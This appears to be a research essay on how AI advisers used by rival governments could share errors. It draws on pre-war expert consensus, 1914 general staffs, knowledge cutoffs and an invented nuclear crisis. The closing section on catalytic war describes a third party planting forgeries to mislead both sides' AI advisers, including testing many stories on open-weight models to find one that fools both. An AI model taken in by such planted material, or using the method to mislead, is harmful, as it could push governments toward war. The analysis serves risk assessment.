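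Lindsay is writing about military automation in general, but if automation lowers the costs of war, that could easily offset the benefit of shared estimates. In the earlier calculation without own-side bias, a correlation of 0.77 reduced the chance that no deal was possible from 17 to 2.5 per cent. If automation also halved the total costs of war from 0.2 to 0.1, that chance would rise to 16 per cent.

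### Agreement before the invasion of Ukraine

In early 2022, Moscow and most Western analysts similarly misjudged how a war between Russia and Ukraine would go. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) reports that most analysts expected Russia to win quickly and most Western analysts shared President Vladimir Putin's belief that Russia would prevail. By one widely used measure, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) recounts that prominent analysts at the West's most influential research organisations confidently predicted a Russian victory within weeks. But the attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still going on two years later.

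The analysts were wrong and very sure of themselves. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a CSIS report by Cohen and O'Brien, finds their certainty as remarkable as their error. Seeing other experts agree may have made them more certain, even if they all relied on the same evidence.

Bad evidence was part of the problem. CNAS (2022), a Washington research institute, summarises a discussion among specialists who pointed to corruption and falsified reports within the Russian armed forces, and to a war plan that ignored the army's own doctrine and had no single commander. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) describes the shock among professional analysts of the Russian military. A language model trained on what these experts had published before the invasion would probably have overrated Russia too, whether the question came from Moscow, Washington or Kyiv.

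Better analysis might not have prevented all of the error. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) argues, in response to the CSIS report, that wars are inherently hard to predict. Some of the experts' agreement may therefore have come from the difficulty of the question, and the same may be true of agreement among AI models.

The shared estimate did not prevent war, because Ukraine, not the Western analysts, would have had to make concessions, and it was determined to resist. Debs models how both sides in such an unequal conflict can believe they have a way to win. The stronger state hopes its opponent will collapse in the first battle. The weaker state hopes to survive that battle and then outlast an enemy that lacks the will to continue. Two governments could therefore get the same AI estimate of whether a capital would fall in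 the first week and still disagree about who would win the war.

A government may also fight when it expects to lose. Fearon cites Finland as a small state that fought the Soviet Union to show that it would be hard to subdue. If Kyiv had shared Moscow's estimate, it might have given in without a fight, losing territory or its independence to an army much weaker than either government believed. It might also have fought anyway. Since Ukraine did resist, the overestimate of Russia's strength gave Moscow a reason to attack but did not give Kyiv enough reason to yield.

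## Shared offensive doctrine in Europe's general staffs before 1914

Before the First World War, officers in France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary believed they would win by attacking and planned to do so, although machine guns, barbed wire and faster-firing rifles had made defence much stronger. Unlike the Western analysts who misjudged the invasion of Ukraine, these officers were preparing to fight each other. Theirs is the best-studied case of rival military advisers apparently making the same mistake, though historians still disagree about how much of a mistake it was.

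The advisers worked in general staffs, permanent groups of officers who plan in peacetime for possible wars. The Prussian staff gained great prestige from the wars that united Germany in 1871, and other countries then adopted its methods (Seligmann 2019, *Pre-war Military Planning*).

### Four plans to attack

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, the outgoing chief of staff, proposed to defeat them one after the other. German armies would go round the French border fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about 40 days after mobilisation (the calling up of reservists), and then turn east (Oliver Stein, *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, 1914-1918-Online, 2021). Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, kept the attack through Belgium but left out the Netherlands. This confined the advance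 to a narrow corridor past the Belgian fortress of Liège, which German troops would have to seize by surprise as soon as war began.

*Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (Cosson, 2014) describes France's Plan XVII as mainly a scheme for gathering the army near the border. It left General Joseph Joffre free to choose where to strike, and senior officers knew he might attack immediately. The previous plan, from 1909, would have held back a large central force to counterattack once the Germans had moved.

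Russian planners moved from defence to attack between 1910 and 1912. *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (Sergeev, 2014) describes a 1910 plan to gather the armies deep inside Russia. Several generals objected but disagreed about what to do instead. Mikhail Alekseev wanted to take Budapest and then Vienna, while Iurii Danilov wanted to invade East Prussia during the sixty days when he expected most German troops to be in France. The 1912 compromise was to attack both Germany and Austria-Hungary before Russia had finished mobilising.

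Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, planned to begin a war with Russia by attacking, even though he had reason to fear that the Russians would outnumber his army by two to one. As Kronenbitter explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)*, his troops would advance north from Galicia, a province on the Russian border, and keep the Russians busy until Germany had beaten France. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, planners allowed 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, for victory in France and Serbia. The same book states that the French, German, Russian and Austro-Hungarian ideas "all resembled one another".

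### How rival staffs came to agree

Marril (2014), in *L'offensive à outrance*, calls all-out attack a doctrine that all the great military powers shared. Rivals did not show each other their plans, so their agreement must have had other sources.

Europe's general staffs came to share an offensive doctrine partly by imitating one another. After losing to Germany in 1871, France copied its enemy's conscript army and staff system, and Austria-Hungary also followed the Prussian model. French officers based their doctrine on the history of Napoleon's and Prussia's campaigns. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, who observed in 1909 that Russia's enemies were preparing to strike rapid and decisive blows and concluded, "We also must follow this example." Even in Belgium, some officers influenced by French ideas wanted to attack.

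The staffs also studied the same wars. In South Africa from 1899 to 1902, Boer farmers with modern rifles inflicted severe defeats on the British. In Manchuria in 1904–05, Russian and Japanese armies fought for weeks at a time among trenches, barbed wire and machine guns. Many foreign officers went to watch. French officers analysed the effects of machine guns in detail, and the staff in Vienna received ample information on how modern fire affected attacking troops.

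But Japan had attacked and won. According to Stein, German officers took this as support for the offensive, despite the immense Japanese losses, and the German army acquired more heavy artillery to break strong defences. Conrad's staff, like most experts elsewhere, made the reports fit its existing ideas by stressing willpower. The reports at first made French officers doubt that a European war could be short and decisive. Cosson suggests that the prospect of an anonymous, deadly and indecisive battlefield then helped push them towards the *offensive à outrance*, or all-out attack, which relied on faith, sacrifice and the bayonet. Japan's victory was weak evidence for these conclusions, since Russia was also facing a revolution at home.

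Some of the reasoning was bad. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms favour the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more.

Foch's calculation does not account for attackers crossing open ground while defenders shelter in trenches. Suppose one defender's bullet in 100 hits an attacker, only one attacker's bullet in 1,000 hits a defender, and the attackers need ten minutes to reach the trench. At one shot a minute each, the attackers lose about 100 men on the way. At ten shots a minute, they lose more than 900, nearly half their force, while the defenders lose about 150. The hit rates are invented to show how faster fire can ruin an attack even when the attackers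 have twice as many rifles.

Other officers understood firepower better and still preferred to attack. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi accepted that defence was stronger on the battlefield, but insisted that attack was far superior in a war as a whole. One of his arguments was that larger armies take longer to move into defensive positions, which is also true of attacking positions.

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, had reached a very different conclusion in a six-volume study of 1898. He predicted that modern rifles and artillery would force armies into trenches and cause ruinous losses in frontal attacks. A war between great powers would therefore become a long stalemate, decided by hunger, bankruptcy and revolution. Bloch based this prediction on earlier wars and the technical performance of weapons, and he died in 1902, before the fighting in Manchuria bore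 out much of it. The staffs could all read his study, but it had little effect on their plans.

Officers also had professional reasons to prefer attack. According to YouScribe's summary, the political scientist Jack Snyder argues in *The Ideology of the Offensive* that organisational biases led planners to favour attack even when their aim was self-defence. Conrad made promotion depend partly on how well officers applied offensive ideas in manoeuvres. In France, a 1905 law cut conscripts' service to two years, and simple attacking tactics were easier to teach in that time. In 1911 General Victor Michel, then head of France's Superior Council of War, took seriously the possibility that Germany would attack through Belgium. Other leaders quickly judged his views too defensive, and Joffre took over the planning.

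The general staffs put these ideas into practice in August 1914. France's attacks in Alsace and Lorraine failed completely, according to 1914-1918-Online's biography of Joffre. By a commonly quoted estimate, 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. The German advance ended in September at the Marne, east of Paris, because the troops were exhausted, too few and badly coordinated. Austria-Hungary failed to conquer Serbia, lost a major battle at Lemberg and had to abandon much of Galicia.

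Attacks sometimes succeeded, as in Russia's advance into Galicia. In East Prussia, the Germans won by counterattacking, although by Sergeev's count their 16 divisions faced 26 Russian ones. The plans failed mainly in their larger aim, which was to decide the war with a few weeks of attack.

### Why agreement did not help in July 1914

The belief had already affected the decisions that led to war. On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. Each army had to decide whether to mobilise at once or give diplomats more time.

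Military leaders thought even a short delay would be very dangerous. On 29 July Joffre warned the French cabinet that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed. Moltke told Austria-Hungary that every hour made the situation worse. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, feared that if Germany fell behind Russia in mobilising, East and West Prussia would be at Russia's mercy. Van Evera points out that such losses were plausible only if attackers had the advantage. If defenders could hold their ground against larger forces, a government could safely let its rival mobilise a day or two earlier.

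Fear of secret preparations made waiting seem even riskier. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilised in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, supported full mobilisation on 30 July 1914 partly because he feared that Germany would complete its preparations in secret. He apparently believed that Russia could mobilise secretly too, until the German ambassador arrived at the ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists across the city.

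The table follows the main steps that Van Evera examines:

| Date in 1914 | Step | Openness | When the other side knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia began preliminary measures | Secret | Berlin was sure by the afternoon of 27 July |
| 25–30 July | France began preliminary measures | Mostly secret | Germany seems to have found out about two days later |
| 29 July | Russia mobilised against Austria-Hungary | Announced | At once |
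| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia ordered full mobilisation | Secret | Berlin had confirmation before noon on 31 July |
| Early August | Germany attacked Liège | Secret until it began | Too late for Belgium to prepare a proper defence |

At 1 p.m. on 31 July, just over an hour after the confirmation from Russia, Germany ordered its own preliminary mobilisation. Van Evera estimates that a government could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first. Leaders on both sides feared a delay of roughly that length, because their shared belief in attack made a small lead look decisive.

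Agreement among the staffs did not protect them from error, because shared overestimates of the gain from moving first add up instead of cancelling out. Each staff also imagined itself as the attacker, so the same belief led each to expect its own attack to succeed. Observers in Berlin reported that the German staff expected to defeat France within four weeks, and Joffre's deputy boasted that 700,000 men would be enough to conquer Europe.

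Van Evera had to infer many of the leaders' motives from scattered remarks, some of them in memoirs by Sazonov and Joffre, who both had reason to present their mobilisations as forced on them. Not everyone in 1914 was so alarmed. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought at one point that Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia. Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

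### Was there a shared error at all?

Van Evera considers the "cult of the offensive" a principal cause of the war. It made moving first seem urgent, encouraged Germany to expand, and made Russia's growing army look like a mortal threat. German leaders feared that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to beat, and some wanted to fight before then. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argues that the technical advantage of defence should have made Europe very stable, but that offensive doctrines made every state fear invasion. If Van Evera and Snyder are right, the general staffs shared a dangerous error.

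Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, agrees that leaders thought it critical to strike first, but argues that their alliances gave them good reasons to plan attacks. For example, if Russian armies had only defended their own border, Germany could have sent nearly all its troops against France and dealt with Russia later. Under an agreement of 1892, Russia had promised to help France with at least 700,000 men if Germany attacked. Sukhomlinov later recalled agreeing with Joffre in 1912 that they should advance on Germany from both sides at once.

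Alliance commitments could have led even a Russian officer who understood machine guns perfectly to recommend an attack. If so, the similar plans are poor evidence of a shared false belief, because states in similar positions may have chosen similar solutions. But alliances do not fully explain the plans. France's commitment to Russia did not require bayonet charges or Foch's calculation that better firearms favoured the attacker. Austria-Hungary's commitment to Germany was a reason to attack Russia, but Conrad also held troops in the Balkans for an attack on Serbia until it was too late for them to help in the first battles in Galicia.

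Later archival work also casts doubt on the traditional view that Germany's military leaders expected a short war. Allied bombers destroyed the Prussian staff's files in April 1945, and for decades historians had to rely on a few surviving papers, above all Schlieffen's memorandum. After the Cold War they gained access to copies of many of the lost documents, which the Red Army had captured. The historian Stig Förster used this material to show that Moltke and almost every other German military leader except Schlieffen expected a long war. Seligmann reports that scholars now generally accept this.

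It also better explains Moltke's changes to the plan. He spared the Netherlands so that a blockaded Germany could import goods through Dutch ports, which would hardly have mattered in a six-week war. Attacking through Belgium could be worthwhile even without a quick victory, because it would give Germany some of the richest industrial areas in western Europe.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe, understood modern warfare, and knew that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Lieber also argues that they did not go to war out of fear that their enemies would move first. If so, Germany did not share the error, and correcting its staff's view of machine guns would not have prevented the war.

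The German evidence is more mixed. Stein finds that many of Schlieffen's students on the staff believed in a short war, as did officials in the Prussian War Ministry, who obstructed Moltke's attempts to build up long-term supplies. Those who expected a short war and those who expected a long one both wanted a powerful offensive, so an officer could expect years of fighting and still overrate what the first attack would achieve.

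Lieber's argument also concerns only Germany, while the evidence that leaders feared secret mobilisation comes mostly from Russia and France. German planners apparently did not think either side could mobilise in secret. Lieber and Van Evera may both be partly right, if German leaders chose war deliberately while Russian and French leaders hurried because they overestimated the danger of waiting.

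The war plans are uncertain evidence of what officers believed. Schlieffen's memorandum called for 96 divisions in the west when Germany had only 72, and the historian Terence Zuber concluded from this that it was a bid for a larger army, not a war plan. Few historians accept his conclusion. In France, Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914* argues that Plan XVII was never a real plan of operations and, citing General de Castelnau's private papers, that blaming the defeats of August 1914 on the doctrine of all-out attack is too simple.

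The later research still supports a shared error, but a narrower one. French and Austro-Hungarian commanders clearly underestimated what firepower would do to their attacks, and leaders in several capitals exaggerated the harm a few days' delay would do. The claim that all the staffs expected a quick victory is much less well supported.

### What carries over to AI advisers

The staffs were separate organisations that kept secrets from their enemies, yet they developed similar beliefs. This supports, by analogy, the idea that two AI advisers can share errors without sharing weights. The staffs drew on the wars in South Africa and Manchuria much as separate companies train their models on the same public web pages. France's imitation of the German army resembles distillation from a rival's model. Conrad's promotions resemble post-training, since both reward answers that a superior or rater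 already prefers.

Bloch's book shows that adding a correct source to those that states share may change little. If a model had been trained on everything that Europeans published about war before 1914, its training data would have included Bloch, but also far more writing by officers who praised attack. Because models' errors can resemble those of the people whose writing they learn from, such a model might well have advised all four governments to mobilise quickly. Today's models have also learned from a century of books that condemn the plans of 1914, so they are less likely to repeat this mistake than one that historians have not yet identified.

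The analogy is weaker here because officers within each army disagreed. Moltke doubted Schlieffen's short war, Alekseev and Danilov disagreed about where to attack, and Michel expected the Germans to come through Belgium. A minister who wanted a second opinion could have found one inside the army. A government that sends all its questions to one model may get some variety by asking repeatedly, but every answer will come from the same training. But a government can consult a different model without threatening anyone's career, whereas French leaders replaced Michel over his dissent.

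AI advice should be easier to change than the plans of 1914, which depended on railway timetables and years of training. When Austria-Hungary switched from fighting Serbia alone to fighting Russia as well, it could not quickly move its Second Army from the Balkans to Galicia, partly because other troops needed the railways first. Officials can reject a model's estimate in a minute if they have not already acted on it. But new errors could spread just as quickly. The Russian staff took two years to replace its defensive plan with an offensive one, while a developer can alter a model's judgements in a single update. If two rivals use versions of the same model and both install the update, their advice could shift in the same direction within days.

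## Knowledge cutoffs and crises without precedent

A model's knowledge stays fixed between updates. If two rival governments use models whose training data end at about the same time, both models will lack the same recent facts, though a search can supply them. A new kind of crisis may also resemble nothing in either model's training data, and a search can't find a precedent if none exists.

### How a cutoff arises

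Developers train a model on text collected up to some date, then spend months on post-training and testing before releasing it. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that major updates to a finished model are rare, because further training is often impractical for a large model and can damage what it has already learned.

A model's knowledge usually thins out well before the stated cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data probably contain less about the final months than about earlier ones. *Dated Data* (2024) identified two further causes: newly collected sets of web pages include a lot of old text, and developers do not remove duplicate pages cleanly.

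Pęzik and colleagues measured how models' knowledge thins near the cutoff by asking 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and looked for dates after which the scores suddenly dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 was therefore about right, but the model's knowledge of the previous two years was patchy. Similarly, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model's cutoff is March 2026, but its knowledge of some subjects stops at January 2025.

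Retrieval is the usual remedy. The system searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model can use facts that were not in its training data. But the model's weights don't change, so it keeps the assumptions it learned from older text. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, without retrieval, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood needed action. The model relied on older, laxer American standards and did not indicate that its information might be out of date, although the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. They warn that even a model with a search tool may not recognise that a question depends on recent events.

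The same thing could happen in a naval crisis. Suppose a navy started loading live ammunition for routine exercises after both sides' models had finished training. A search for the latest news would show that its ships were loading ammunition. Unless someone also searched for changes in the navy's routine, both models might still treat this as preparation for an attack.

### How closely the cutoffs cluster

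The table gives stated cutoffs for recent American models. The dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind, and two weaker third-party listings, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* and Llamaha.

| Developer | Model | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
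| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some subjects |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | December 2025 |

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff date for Claude Fable 5.2 as for the older Fable 5.1. Google states no cutoff for Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*.

These cutoffs fall within about six months of one another. None of the models in the table was trained on events after June 2026, but their knowledge of events earlier that year differs. For example, the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 came just after Grok 4.3's cutoff but before those of the Claude and GPT models.

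Chinese developers publish less about cutoffs, and DeepSeek and Zhipu stated none for the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested in 2025. The measured dates are therefore the best basis for comparing the two countries. The seven models below all came out between May and August 2025. The prompt told each model to admit when it did not know, and the last column shows how often it declined to answer questions about later events.

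| Model | Country | Stated cutoff | Last sharp drop in knowledge | Declined to answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | November 2024 | January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | January 2025 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | January 2025 | June 2024 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | China | July 2025 | January 2025 | 67% |
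| GLM-4.5 | China | None | January 2025 | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | None | July 2024 | 85% |

Except for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the models' measured cutoffs fall within about seven months of one another, and the Chinese cutoffs are within the American range. An American and a Chinese model from the same summer would therefore have missed many of the same events. These models are now old, and newer Chinese ones may differ.

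Armed forces probably use models with older knowledge than the public does. GPT-6.2 Astra came out six months after its cutoff. There is little public evidence about how long military approval takes, but if it took another six months and officers then used the model for a year, its knowledge would be two years old by the end. Box's *AWS Claude Fable 5 model card* lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 1 July and a Defense Department authorisation that covers only unclassified data. The PLA can download Chinese open weights as soon as they appear, which avoids one delay, but the knowledge in the copy on its network will not be updated until someone replaces that copy.

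### The first hours after Maduro's capture

On the morning of the raid, the magazine WIRED asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, as well as the search service Perplexity, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. WIRED's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Claude first answered that it had no information about an invasion, then searched the news and summarised the morning's events. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* recounts that Perplexity also got the story wrong, while Gemini got it right.

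The ChatGPT answer that Marcus quotes also explained the reports away as confusion that might come from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. This is more dangerous than a lack of information, because it might lead an official to dismiss a true warning as a rumour.

No model could have learned about the raid in training, so all four services started with the same gap in their knowledge, yet two answered correctly and two wrongly. They probably differed in whether they searched and how they used the results. Perplexity advertises real-time answers and still failed, so having a search tool is not enough. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don’t they* similarly argues that chatbots that can search are not necessarily optimised for questions about breaking news. One question to four services is a very small test, and a defence ministry could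 require its system to search every time.

Searching the web can also introduce shared errors. AI-generated pictures of Maduro's capture spread online almost immediately, as Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* documents. The capture was real, but a future fake might show an event that never happened, such as a ship sinking or a missile launch. If two governments' systems searched the same websites in the first hour, both might find the same fake.

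### Forecasts after the cutoff

Officials also ask about events that haven't happened yet. La Verdad's *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok sobre cómo reaccionarían* (2026) summarises a Time report that President Trump asked Grok, at a private meeting in December 2025, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. A search could have found opinion polls, or accounts of how Panamanians reacted when American forces seized Manuel Noriega in 1990, but not how Venezuelans would react to an event that hadn't happened.

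In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) measured how much retrieval helps with such questions. They took 216 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, split almost evenly between "yes" and "no" outcomes. Nine open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, forecast each outcome as of the day before betting closed. The models first relied on their training alone, then searched an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, restricted to those from before the forecast date.

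The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scored 0.234 without retrieval, barely better than that, and 0.179 with it. Retrieval improved the scores of eight of the nine models, but mainly on events that Reddit users had discussed in advance. Where the archive held only speculation, retrieval made the forecasts worse.

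This test probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because Ye and colleagues chose questions for which the archive held strong evidence. Few of the questions concerned geopolitics. Retrieval did harm when it drew on speculation, which is most of what people write in the first hours of an unfamiliar crisis.

Evidence on other systems is mixed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), an August survey, notes that forecasting systems often underuse the text they retrieve. It also reports that human experts outperformed the models on ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Several of the strongest current models came out after the survey.

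Researchers need new questions, whose outcomes the model doesn't already know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared telling a model to forget an outcome with real ignorance of it, and found the instruction a poor substitute.

### Two advisers that both recall Cuba

New weapons can appear with little warning. Three weeks after the raid on Caracas, Trump said American forces had used a weapon called the "discombobulator" (Sullivan, 2026, *Trump says U.S. used ‘discombobulator’ weapon in Maduro raid*). A government facing such a weapon would have had little to compare it with, and a search on the day of the raid would have returned mostly guesses.

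Suppose states A and B both have nuclear weapons, and B tests a new microwave weapon in orbit on one of its own dead satellites. The beam spreads further than B's engineers expected and disables four of the satellites that A uses to detect missile launches. B's government doesn't know this. A accuses B of an attack and puts its missile forces on alert. B believes the accusation is false and puts its own missile forces on alert.

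Both governments ask their AI advisers what the other side wants and what to do next. Retrieval gives both models the latest public facts about the test, the accusation and the two alerts. But their training data contain no crisis in which one nuclear power accidentally blinded another, so both models draw on the best-known confrontation over a new weapon, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States blockaded the island. After 13 days Moscow agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

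The comparison sounds reasonable but fails on the points that matter most:

| | Cuba, 1962 | The invented crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Was the provocation deliberate? | Yes | No, and B does not know that it did any damage |
| Could the accused state undo it? | Yes, by removing the missiles | No, the satellites are dead |
| Could the accuser see what its rival was doing? | Yes, from aerial photographs | Only partly, because it has lost warning satellites |
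| How long was there to decide? | Days | Perhaps minutes, if another sensor gives a false alarm |

A's adviser assumes that B disabled the satellites on purpose and recommends public pressure until B backs down. B's adviser takes A's alert as the opening move in a negotiation and recommends holding out for a trade. These are mirrored errors, because each government now sees a deliberate strategy in what the other did out of ignorance or fear. The advisers also make a same-direction error, since both expect to have days for bargaining. The most useful step would be for B to share its test data and help A monitor launches until A could replace the satellites. Neither adviser suggests this, because nothing similar ended the crisis of 1962.

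It is only a conjecture that real models would both choose the Cuban missile crisis as an analogy. Writers have covered that crisis exhaustively, but in Parikh's census the most common words were often not the ones models chose most often. Models from many companies did share the same top choices, so two advisers might settle on the same analogy even if it isn't Cuba.

Few crises lack any precedent. In July 1962, three months before the Cuban missile crisis, an American nuclear test in space called Starfish Prime unintentionally damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1. That is a better match for B's accident, and a search could find it, but someone would first have to suspect an accident. A model that had already chosen the Cuban crisis as the precedent might search only for accounts of blockades and secret bargains.

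### Whether novelty is a common point of failure

Human analysts can also make correlated errors in a crisis without precedent. In 1962 Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Soviet officers remembered the surprise German invasion of June 1941. Analysts in Washington and Moscow could start from these different precedents and still both conclude that the other side might strike without warning. AI advisers make matters worse only if they err more often than human analysts would, or if their errors coincide more often.

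Like hard exam questions, unfamiliar crises can make two advisers fail together even if they have nothing in common. Suppose that the earlier error rate of 10 per cent holds for familiar crises, but that each adviser misjudges an unfamiliar one 50 per cent of the time. The chance that both are wrong is then:

| Correlation between errors | Familiar crisis | Unfamiliar crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% |
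| 0.4 | 4.6% | 35% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

With invented error rates and a correlation of 0.4 between the two models' errors, replacing one model with another whose errors are unrelated would cut the chance that both err in an unfamiliar crisis from 35 to 25 per cent. In a familiar crisis, the same change would cut that chance by more than three quarters. Buying a different model may therefore prevent a smaller share of double errors in unfamiliar crises, when the two governments most need the help.

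A model would do less harm by answering that it had no close precedent than by confidently offering a bad one. The tests by Pęzik and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because most of the models usually declined to answer questions about events after their cutoffs. But a missing fact is probably easier to recognise than a misleading analogy. A model has no answer available when asked who won last week's election, but when asked about B's test it can draw on the whole history of the Cuban crisis.

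The two governments also rarely learn about an event at the same time. Washington knew about the raid on Caracas before it began, while other governments had to find out from their own intelligence or the news. Secret reports can also make the two sides' advice differ. B's engineers have measurements from the weapon test, and A's have the last signals from the satellites. If B's government gave its adviser the measurements, the model might identify the damage as accidental within minutes. A's adviser would keep treating the damage as deliberate until B shared the measurements and A believed them.

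## How a third party could exploit a weakness that both sides share

The errors described so far were accidental, but a third party that wanted a conflict between the two governments could also try to mislead both of their AI advisers deliberately. If the same falsehoods tend to fool both advisers, one well-chosen falsehood might be enough.

### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists called this kind of danger catalytic war. They mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, as the political scientist James Johnson explains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In chemistry, a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. An academic journal published Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* in 1962.

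In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling complained that novelists had described more explicitly than analysts how a third party might start a war between rival states. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, for example, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia.

Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." By this reasoning, a third party's mischief could start a war only if it led a government to decide to attack. Schelling thought this hard to imagine unless each side saw a great advantage in striking first and knew that the other side saw it too. Without that advantage, a government that receives an alarming report can wait for better evidence.

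The political scientist Vipin Narang later used "catalytic" to describe a nuclear posture. According to MIT News, a state with this posture uses a small nuclear arsenal to get a superpower, usually the United States, to intervene on its behalf. The state wants protection from its own enemy rather than a war between two other powers. Narang's examples are Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s, and Arms Control Wonk (2015) also lists South Africa.

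### Johnson's argument

Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that a third party may no longer need a nuclear weapon to start a catalytic war, because it could instead manipulate the information that nuclear powers use to make decisions. Many people had thought catalytic war unlikely because a terrorist group had little chance of getting a nuclear weapon. In the Modern War Institute article, Johnson gives three reasons why such manipulation is getting easier: decision-makers face more data than they can check, nuclear command systems are becoming more automated, and AI lets people make convincing fakes with little effort.

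A single false news story can mislead a senior official. In 2016, a website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel knew that it had made no such threat, so its defence ministry could correct the mistake by saying that the story was false.

Johnson also describes three invented crises:

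- A group secretly carries out a cyber operation against two rival states, and each state blames the other.
- Someone floods the internet with false satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers, and its rival attacks.
- A state hires hackers to plant a fake video in another state's AI-assisted intelligence system. The video shows a rival's commanders planning an attack.

Only the cyber operation deceives both sides directly, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack". These scenarios illustrate what could happen but are not evidence of how likely it is. Johnson published the argument before ChatGPT existed and does not consider what would happen if both governments consulted related models.

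### What related models add

Each government knows what it has done itself, so a single falsehood can mislead two governments only if it concerns something that neither knows firsthand. For example, a forged order for state A's navy to attack may fool B, but A can say that it gave no such order.

Suppose a fire sinks a ferry in a disputed strait, and a third party publishes forged evidence that a naval mine sank it. A and B each know that they laid no mine, so each suspects the other. If A's adviser accepts the forgery and B's rejects it, B's government can stay calm and tell A what is wrong with the evidence. If both advisers accept it, both governments go on alert, and neither can correct the other.

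A false story that fools one side's AI adviser is more likely to fool the other's if the two advisers use related models. But an attacker who could test many stories in advance would need to find only one that fools both. Using unrelated models would make that search longer, though it might still succeed. Open-weight models are easier to study this way because anyone can run a private copy, although the governments' security staff can also use a copy to look for weaknesses first.

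The forgery has to get through several stages to cause a confrontation. It must reach both advisers, both must misread it, officials on both sides must accept the advice, and the two governments' reactions must then feed each other's fears. To see how much the overlap between models matters, suppose that:

- the forgery has a 50 per cent chance of reaching both advisers;
- each adviser that receives it has a 40 per cent chance of misreading it;
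- if both misread it, there is a 25 per cent chance that officials on both sides accept the advice;
- if they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody corrects the mistake in time.

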